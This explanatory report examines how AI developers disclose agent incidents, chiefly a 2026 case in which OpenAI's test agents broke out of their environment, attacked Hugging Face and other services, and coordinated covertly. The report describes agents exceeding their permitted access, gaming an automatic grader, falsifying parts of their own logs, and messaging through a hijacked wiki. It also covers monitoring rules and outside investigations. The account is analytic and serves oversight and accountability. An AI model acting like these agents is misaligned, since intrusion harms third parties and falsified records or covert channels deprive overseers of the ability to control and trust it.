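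Schlangen (2026) argues in *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports* that the Act may not cover many control incidents anyway. Protection depends largely on what the report describes and which agency receives it first. When Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications during a test, nobody had attacked the State Department's computers, so it is debatable whether an account of that event contains the threat information the Act covers. NIST, NSA and CISA encourage developers to tell government about such incidents, but their guidance does not explain how to do so without losing the Act's protection. Schlangen wants the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to add examples involving AI agents to their official guidance on the Act. This would be an easy improvement if Congress keeps the Act in force.

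Hoefer describes a proposal by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, to extend reporting to near misses and find ways to encourage early, candid reports. Strong protection is easiest to offer for near misses because nobody has been hurt, so it takes no compensation away from a victim. The report may also be the only way for anyone else to learn of the weakness. The immunity that NASA's scheme gives pilots excludes accidents for similar reasons.

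Where someone has been harmed, the objection to a safe harbour is that it excuses negligence. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the American privacy group EPIC, opposes a Senate bill on telecoms security that would limit companies' liability and the states' power to act against them. It calls the proposal dangerous at a time when AI is finding software weaknesses much faster than before. EPIC was not writing about the White House plan, but the same concern applies. In the invented example, a developer with a q of 0.5 discloses with or without the safe harbour. Halving S therefore leads to no extra disclosure from it, but the developer loses 30 from the incident instead of 80 and so has less reason to prevent the next one.

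Supporters reply that punishment leads companies to hide problems. Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because a report automatically brought punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, where manufacturers have reasons to come forward and face consequences if they don't. Both views are opinions, but Parker's answers the objection better because it keeps the penalty for staying silent.

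The disagreement is partly about which liability to remove. A regulator could agree not to use a company's own prompt and complete report as grounds for fining it, while leaving victims free to claim compensation and prosecutors free to act on recklessness. The company would lose this protection if it left out known incidents or failed to carry out the repairs. This arrangement would lower S by less than developers want, but it would preserve most of their reason to be careful.

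American law keeps air crash reports out of court. Doing the same for AI incident reports would be riskier, because someone harmed by an AI agent may have no evidence except the developer's own logs, while the families of crash victims can prove their case from wreckage and flight recorders. Any rule that protected the reports would have to let plaintiffs demand those logs.

### What a developer may withhold, and for how long

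Some details should stay secret for a while even if publishing them would pose no legal risk to the developer. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

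This disclosure concerned a danger rather than an incident, but it shows what a company can usefully say without revealing a method. People who run important systems learned, without needing the proof, that they should change their cryptography sooner and what they should change it to. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The public therefore did not have to rely entirely on two companies with an interest in advertising their models.

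Because the companies were vague, Bitcoin's price fell sharply and people had to guess which systems were safe. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. If that is right, the companies might have spared many people some worry by saying so themselves, although each algorithm they rule out also narrows an attacker's search.

The usual 90-day wait before publishing would be too short here, because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Even after a sender switches systems, someone who recorded their encrypted traffic in 2026 could use a published method to read it. But two companies found these weaknesses independently, so others may find them too, and nobody knows how much time secrecy gives defenders. It makes sense to set dates for reviewing the decision with government cryptographers, and to publish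 early if there are signs that attackers already have the method.

Most incidents are simpler, and each kind of detail has its own reason for secrecy and its own natural end.

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | Who should have it anyway | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That an incident happened, its dates and the number of parties affected | Only a short delay to warn those at risk | Everyone | Within days of warning them |
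| Victims' names | Their privacy, and weaknesses they have yet to repair | The victims and, where the law requires, an authority | When they agree, which may be never |
| How the agent got in | Attackers could copy it | Whoever can repair the weakness | After the repair, or at a fixed deadline |
| Transcripts | They may contain passwords or personal data | Independent investigators | Once someone has removed those parts |
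| Training methods | Trade secrets | Investigators bound to confidentiality | Possibly never, but with a description of the cause |

The table should not include embarrassment or the fear that a timeline will show how late the company was. Companies will be tempted to present these motives as security concerns, and readers can't judge an omission they don't know about. A developer should therefore state what kind of detail it has left out, why, and what would allow it to publish that detail. Anthropic did most of this in July. It said it was withholding transcripts to protect the affected organisations, and promised a lightly redacted version of one within a week. It also said it would work towards releasing the others, but set no date.

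## A worked case: how OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, neither company knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI made its own announcement five days later. Both companies later published longer accounts and corrected them, so outsiders can compare what each company disclosed with what it knew at the time.

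### From the first warning to publication

A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the fullest timeline. By 26 May, agents in the company's training runs were leaving one another messages on an internal service and had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

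The agents' activity overloaded the internal service on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff rebuilt it, told its maker about a flaw and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet see the significance of the messages between agents. Four days after the tests resumed, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

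Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and published a short notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The notice advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The company had told law enforcement. It was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data and did not know which model had powered them, but users could protect themselves without that information.

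OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators at OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company on 20 July to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because its attacker had stolen them. OpenAI then realised that its own models were the attacker, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which relies on a talk by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July.

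According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered the 19 July alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore missed that attack and caught a different one, six days after Hugging Face ended the first. Hugging Face had found one of OpenAI's hostnames in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified OpenAI before long.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
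| A team sees unauthorised activity (about 26 May) to agents entering Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | About 46 days |
| The alert that did not stop the test (27 June) to agents entering Hugging Face's systems | 14 days |
| Agents entering Hugging Face's systems to Hugging Face's notice (16 July) | 5 days |
| Agents entering Hugging Face's systems to OpenAI's second alert (19 July) | 8 days |
| Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI making the connection (20 July) | 4 days |
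| OpenAI making the connection to notifying Hugging Face | Same day |
| OpenAI making the connection to publication (21 July) | 1 day |
| OpenAI's first account to its technical report (26 August) | 36 days |
| A team sees unauthorised activity to OpenAI publishing that fact (26 August) | About 92 days |

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it acted faster than any of the usual legal deadlines would have required. Nearly all the avoidable delay came earlier, when staff had seen parts of the problem but nobody had connected them.

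### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but set no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI the next day to release the details.

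Hugging Face published its own postmortem on 27 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's later article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the date as 29 July, but this must be a mistake, because *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) was already discussing the postmortem on the 28th.

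On 28 July OpenAI added seven points to its statement, and on 29 July it added a note about its outside advisers. On 5 August its staff traced the agents' behaviour back to May in a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference. Three weeks later the company published its technical report along with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| | 21 July | 28 July | 26 August |
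|---|---|---|---|
| Models responsible | A combination, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | The second model was an internal prototype, never intended for release | The internal model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part |
| Outside services touched, besides Hugging Face | None mentioned | Four accounts on four services, plus some public web tools | Details of two: a Modal customer's application and an account with an unnamed "Organization 1" |
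| What the models were after | Solutions to the test | No change | Solutions, according to the technical report. According to the summary, many agents already had answers and wanted the grader to accept them |
| What staff had known earlier | Nothing mentioned | Nothing mentioned | The team's observations in May, the June alert and the security incident of 5 July |

### Honest revision or omission

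The growing list of outside services looks like honest revision, since OpenAI said on 28 July that it was still finding cases. It can't be blamed for leaving out what it had not yet discovered. OpenAI did not name the services and said it would notify their owners directly. The first name came from Modal, a cloud computing company, which confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agents had broken into one of its customers' assets.

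Investigators also needed time to establish the models' aim, because they had to read the agents' reasoning and messages. The agents had worked out how to produce answers but feared that the automatic grader would reject them as cheating, so many kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, gave Forlini much the same explanation. OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to steal solutions, so the two documents it published on the same day aren't fully consistent.

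The description of the internal model is different, because OpenAI must have known on 21 July whether it planned to release that model. "Pre-release" suggested a product close to launch, and OpenAI was then seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model. The wording made the company look worse than the truth did, so OpenAI was more likely careless than trying to conceal something.

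Another sentence in the first statement is harder to excuse. Immediately after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had discovered the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that the intrusion was connected to the attack the day before it published the statement. Most readers would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. The August documents give an accurate account but do not mention that the earlier sentence was misleading.

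The most serious omission from OpenAI's first statement is the earlier warnings. The people writing it may not have known about them, or may not yet have seen how they were related. As far as outsiders can tell, the team that noticed the activity in May was not in charge of security. But OpenAI had formally opened the 5 July security incident only 16 days before it published the statement, and that incident involved agents taking over the same internal service they later used to reach the internet. Someone preparing the statement had probably heard of it.

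By 5 August, lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's omissions. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk includes the agents' activity in May and the July outage, but neither the team's observations nor the June alert. OpenAI has not published when its investigators learned of either, so it is unclear whether the company withheld them or was still finding out. Internal messages could show which. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

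OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI conceded only a missed opportunity in the first version but a fault in the second, and an admission of fault is more useful to anyone suing the company.

Hugging Face revised its account too. Its postmortem originally placed the agents' base for the attack on another provider's infrastructure, in a passage Willison quoted on 28 July. By 3 August, the text quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* attributed the base to a user of that provider. The difference mattered to Modal because the agents had not compromised its own platform. Forlini reported that Hugging Face made a change about Modal "quietly" on 29 July. Hugging Face published a dated correction on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The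 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach argues that revising an account as evidence arrives is not a failure of public reporting, but that revising it silently would be. Readers could compare the versions of this passage only because bloggers had copied them.

### The two reports compared

Hugging Face's postmortem is the better record of what the agents did. The company recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It explained that it had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they were using and matched them with its own logs. Forlini notes that the postmortem includes lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all prose, followed by a table of events. OpenAI's summary does quote some of the agents' messages and reasoning.

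Hugging Face was also careful about the limits of its findings. The agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Dubach points out that they also reached an internal database, source code and a store of 136 keys. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had received tampered software.

According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face published because "the technique matters more than the incident". Hugging Face could be candid more easily because most of the blame lay elsewhere, but it still had to describe weaknesses in its own systems. In its first notice, the company described improved alerts that would reach staff within minutes on "any day of the week". The attack had taken place largely over a weekend, so the old arrangements had presumably been too slow.

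Only OpenAI could explain why the models had behaved as they did. It blamed impossible tasks, models trained to be very persistent, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. Training had also rewarded some agents for solving tasks by unintended routes. The best evidence concerns the impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

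(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

That association is very strong, but it doesn't prove that difficulty alone was responsible. Agents also spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join in. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's report that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers, because OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs.

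OpenAI admitted more escalation failures than Hugging Face did, though it also had more of them to admit. It disclosed the decision to let the test continue in June and conceded in its summary that weaknesses in its response had contributed to the incident. It did not explain why the team's observations in May did not reach the people who could have acted on them, and it was still reviewing those processes separately.

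Forlini noticed that OpenAI had also left out the prompt that researchers gave the agents. She asked OpenAI about it and got no reply. The prompt matters because when Anthropic reran its own incidents, it found that a clear prohibition, or permission to abandon a task, could completely change a model's behaviour. Without seeing the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's agents were given any such prohibition or permission.

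OpenAI also did not release the full logs, although it shared many transcripts with METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had written to the company on 10 August, called its reply "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs he had requested. Raw logs could expose victims' credentials, which was a reason not to publish them all, but a redacted selection would have let readers check OpenAI's account against the kind of evidence Hugging Face had provided.

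### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. The main commitments are:

- to narrow or remove research systems' access to the internet, and to run risky code in more isolated environments;
- to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations;
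- to alert staff at any hour to the most severe events, and to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false;
- to build tools that can stop a whole class of tests at once, and eventually do so if nobody answers an alert;
- to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible;
- to set severity levels for misbehaviour, and to specify which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

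The 30-minute rule is the easiest to test against the incident. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents began reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If they had received the alert promptly and followed the new rule, they would have paused the tests by about 12:35, about two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

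The rule would also have changed the decision of 27 June, but only if staff had graded the alert among the most severe, which are the only alerts the rule covers. Responders that day found a genuine explanation for the alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, staff must pause unless the alert is false, even if they can explain it. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published the plan, so someone could still have given the June alert a lower grade and let the test run.

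OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. The plan also has few deadlines or named owners. Some measures were already in place, but OpenAI said it was "developing" or "working on" others, so it is hard to tell when those would be overdue.

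### What came out in September

Nine days after the technical report, outside researchers disclosed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a long-dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on a site that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) notes that this statement followed the news agency's own report on the agents.

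Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the episode for weeks. If so, the company probably knew about the wiki when it published the technical report. The wiki was directly relevant to that report, which discussed at length how agents had learned to communicate without permission. OpenAI could reply that the report was about Hugging Face, and that its July update had briefly mentioned a few accounts agents accessed during other tests. Whatever the reason, the wiki's absence was still an omission, as OpenAI more or less conceded.

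Mills lists what else followed later in the month: the leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, the breach of an Australian government website, and attempts to hack other sites, including some run by the US government. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked" and called the Hugging Face incident the most severe the company had seen.

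These disclosures suggest that in August OpenAI either had an incomplete picture of its agents' past behaviour or was publishing only part of it. They don't show that the August fixes failed. The Australian breach, for example, happened in June, before OpenAI had adopted any of them. The pause is evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop work when it had doubts, and that it was not satisfied with the safeguards it had announced a month earlier.

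The August plan contained detailed rules for noticing and stopping misbehaviour, but on disclosure it offered little beyond notifying affected parties "where appropriate". It had no rule for when to tell the public, a weakness that became clear in September. OpenAI tried to supply such a rule in a framework it published later that month, after others had found the wiki.

### Measured against the federal guidance

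NIST, NSA and CISA issued their guidance in October 2026, so OpenAI could not have followed it in July. The guidance is still a useful standard because it treats notifying affected parties, telling government and informing the public as separate steps. The break-in at Hugging Face was plainly a control incident.

OpenAI did well to contact Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. A week after its first statement, the company was still finding cases involving other accounts and said it would continue to notify their owners, but it did not publish the dates of those notifications.

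It is unclear what, if anything, OpenAI told the government. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI's technical report names the security firms, researchers and companies that OpenAI worked with, but mentions no report to a government agency. California's law probably did not require one, because nobody was hurt. The clause on models that deceive their developer comes closest to applying, but OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. The clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

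OpenAI informed the public quickly and kept adding to its account, which is consistent with the guidance. Its failure came earlier. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered the takeover of the internal service. This was already a control incident by the agencies' criteria, even though it was inside the company's own network and no outsider had yet reported harm. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw, but it seems to have treated the event as an ordinary security problem and restarted its tests two days later.

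Even earlier, on 26 May, agents in a separate training run had used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no connection with the July attack, and it is not known whether the team that noticed unauthorised internet access saw this part of it. If somebody had followed up, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before agents broke into its systems.

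## Judging a published account and whether the fixes hold

Readers of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in depend on the company for most of the evidence. OpenAI kept the logs, decided which ones to search and wrote the report. Outsiders could check parts of it only because Hugging Face had kept records too. In most control incidents, no second party has such records. When Anthropic published its first explanation of its own break-ins, no outside reader could have shown it was wrong, and it stood until Anthropic withdrew it.

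### The first outside investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist, examine the Hugging Face incident. This was apparently the first time a developer had allowed this for a control incident. The outsiders published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outsiders' is 91.

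Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

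OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read came from the last seven days of it. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI had investigated. It also excluded whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work, so nobody from outside checked them.

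The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the messages agents had left for one another. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators also could not search the company's systems and had to ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions.

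OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It withheld some context about how the internal model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators' private report to the company had contained over a hundred. The published version opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement relies on the investigators' judgement of what was important, but they had seen the text before and after redaction.

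### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's August report drew partly on the outsiders' work, so it is fairest to compare their findings with the company's July statements, which did not convey the scale of what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The internal model accounted for around 95% of the activity. Agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, mostly to help one another get past the automatic grader. The investigators rarely saw an agent trying to deceive a human.

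The investigators also described part of the agents' prompt, which OpenAI did not publish in August. They reported that each agent was instructed to use only one intended method and warned that it would fail if it used another. The agents therefore had a clear limit on method, but without the full text, outsiders cannot tell how clearly the prompt dealt with other people's computers. The investigators dated the agents' first takeover of OpenAI's internal service to 26 June, nine days before the company opened a security incident about it.

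The investigators' most important finding for anyone judging an incident report may be that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An honest developer could therefore publish a false account because its logs were wrong.

The investigators checked the completeness of their material by comparing the two sets of records. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small pieces missing, so they estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' actual activity on the message board. This check gives stronger assurance than a company's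 statement that it handed over everything, but OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the check would have missed anything omitted from both.

The amount of material created another weakness. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300 transcripts if each were only that long. The investigators therefore had the transcripts read by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but were not confident they would have detected it.

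### A good precedent or a controlled one

Wijk and colleagues think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, gave them unredacted transcripts and kept responding to their complaints about the data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. For the third they received 1,196, selected by a much simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit if it had only wanted a friendly endorsement.

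Critics saw the same terms as proof that the investigation was not really independent. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that it had reportedly dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything and whether it had told them about the German wiki that other agents had taken over. Others objected that an investigation can't be independent if the company being investigated can cut the text and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

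The investigators provide the best evidence for that last objection. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Few auditors would admit to this pressure, and the admission makes the findings easier to trust, but the investigators faced it because they had no right of access.

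Both sides have a point, mostly about different things. The findings on what the agents did that week seem reliable, because the investigators had the raw material and tested it for gaps. The restrictions did the most harm by keeping the investigators from asking certain questions, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Nine days after publication, other researchers revealed the wiki. Readers therefore have reason to trust the investigation within its scope, but not to take it as an endorsement of the company's wider conduct or repairs.

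### Resident assessors

The next step was to bring in outsiders before anything went wrong. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported embedding evaluators inside developers for weeks or longer. More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who are independent of the company, represent several kinds of expertise, can publish their methods and findings, are protected from retaliation and have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff. They also asked that redactions be limited in time and protect only specific interests, such as security and privacy. Several signatories work for evaluators, so they were partly proposing terms for work they would do themselves.

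Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It compared the team to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

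On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Of all the assignments, this comes closest to checking whether the repairs promised in August are working. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

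The other two assessors have published detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for problems such as deception.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
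|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Scoped: selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | Scoped: a handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Company veto over findings | None | None over unfavourable findings, but statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | None in general, but no results on models used only inside the company |
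| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two public reports | One public report, with the full version going to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affected the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

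The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction in the table. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but wrote that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September.

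Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they still allowed it to withhold a lot of evidence from the first major result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing but had to take the conclusions largely on trust. An incident report redacted in the same way might show that an outsider believed the company's explanation, without giving engineers elsewhere enough detail to look for the same fault.

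Some critics doubt that any voluntary arrangement can work. A month before the METR team was announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

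These criticisms are strongest in the most important case, when an assessor finds something that would seriously damage the company. In ordinary cases, an outsider who reads the internal discussion and then publishes is still much better than none. In a six-week pilot, an assessor can examine a set of tests but can't establish whether a repair made in August still works the following spring. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns.

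### An investigation board for AI

A public board could have a legal right to investigate, so it would not need the company's invitation. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" modelled on the NTSB. The two bills now in Congress would create versions of it, and Senator Markey's would include the power to subpoena witnesses. Blumenthal argues for mandatory independent auditing through his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has a more modest proposal. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, with particular attention to what drove the agents. This would not require a new agency, but a company could still refuse.

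The August investigation suggests that a board would need the power to choose its own dates and questions, collect logs directly instead of requesting them, and order the company to preserve the model. It would also need to publish its conclusions without the company's consent, while keeping dangerous details secret.

One reasonable objection to a board is that the people who understand these systems best mostly work for the developers, recently did, or hope to. Gyges's complaint about METR's social ties would apply to many of the people a board could hire. The NTSB manages a similar conflict with aircraft manufacturers, but it has had decades to build a permanent staff.

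Volume is a harder problem, because no AI board could investigate every incident as the NTSB does with air accidents. The August investigation took 18 person-days on site and about $400,000 of computing, mostly to study one week. At that rate, the 4,500 escape attempts in the earlier example would take:

4,500 × 18 = 81,000 person-days

4,500 × $400,000 = $1.8 billion

These are not forecasts, because most attempts would be far simpler to investigate than the Hugging Face attack. But they mean that a board would have to select perhaps a dozen cases a year and leave the rest to companies and regulators. The board would need to publish its selection criteria, or people would suspect it of avoiding well-connected companies.

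Another objection is that the threat of an investigation would make developers search less and write down less. The danger is real, but keeping the board's reports out of lawsuits, as is done with air crashes, would reduce it. To avoid the fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a successor would also need members with fixed terms and a budget that officials who disliked its findings couldn't easily cut. The attack on Hugging Face best shows why such a board is needed, but Markey's board might have had no authority over it because it was limited to federal systems and critical infrastructure.

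None of these objections seems to rule out a small board with a narrow task, but they are reasons not to expect the board to police the industry, which even the NTSB can't do.

### What incident databases add

Most incidents will never get an outside investigator. For these, a reader may have only the company's account and whatever journalists, victims and researchers have written. Several public collections gather this material.

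Anyone can submit a published report of an event to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it qualifies and group all reports of the same event under one incident number. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mainly on software, which scans large numbers of news articles, picks out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and clusters articles about the same event. Academic trackers add analysis. One at MIT uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm. This is quick and consistent, but the results reflect both the gaps in the database and the model's mistakes.

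These collections have an advantage over company postmortems, because a company can't keep an embarrassing incident out of them once a newspaper has covered it. They also make old cases easy to find. Someone reading xAI's promises of May 2025 could look up the similar failure in February, and an engineer planning a product can see how similar ones have gone wrong. A single well-documented entry is enough for either purpose.

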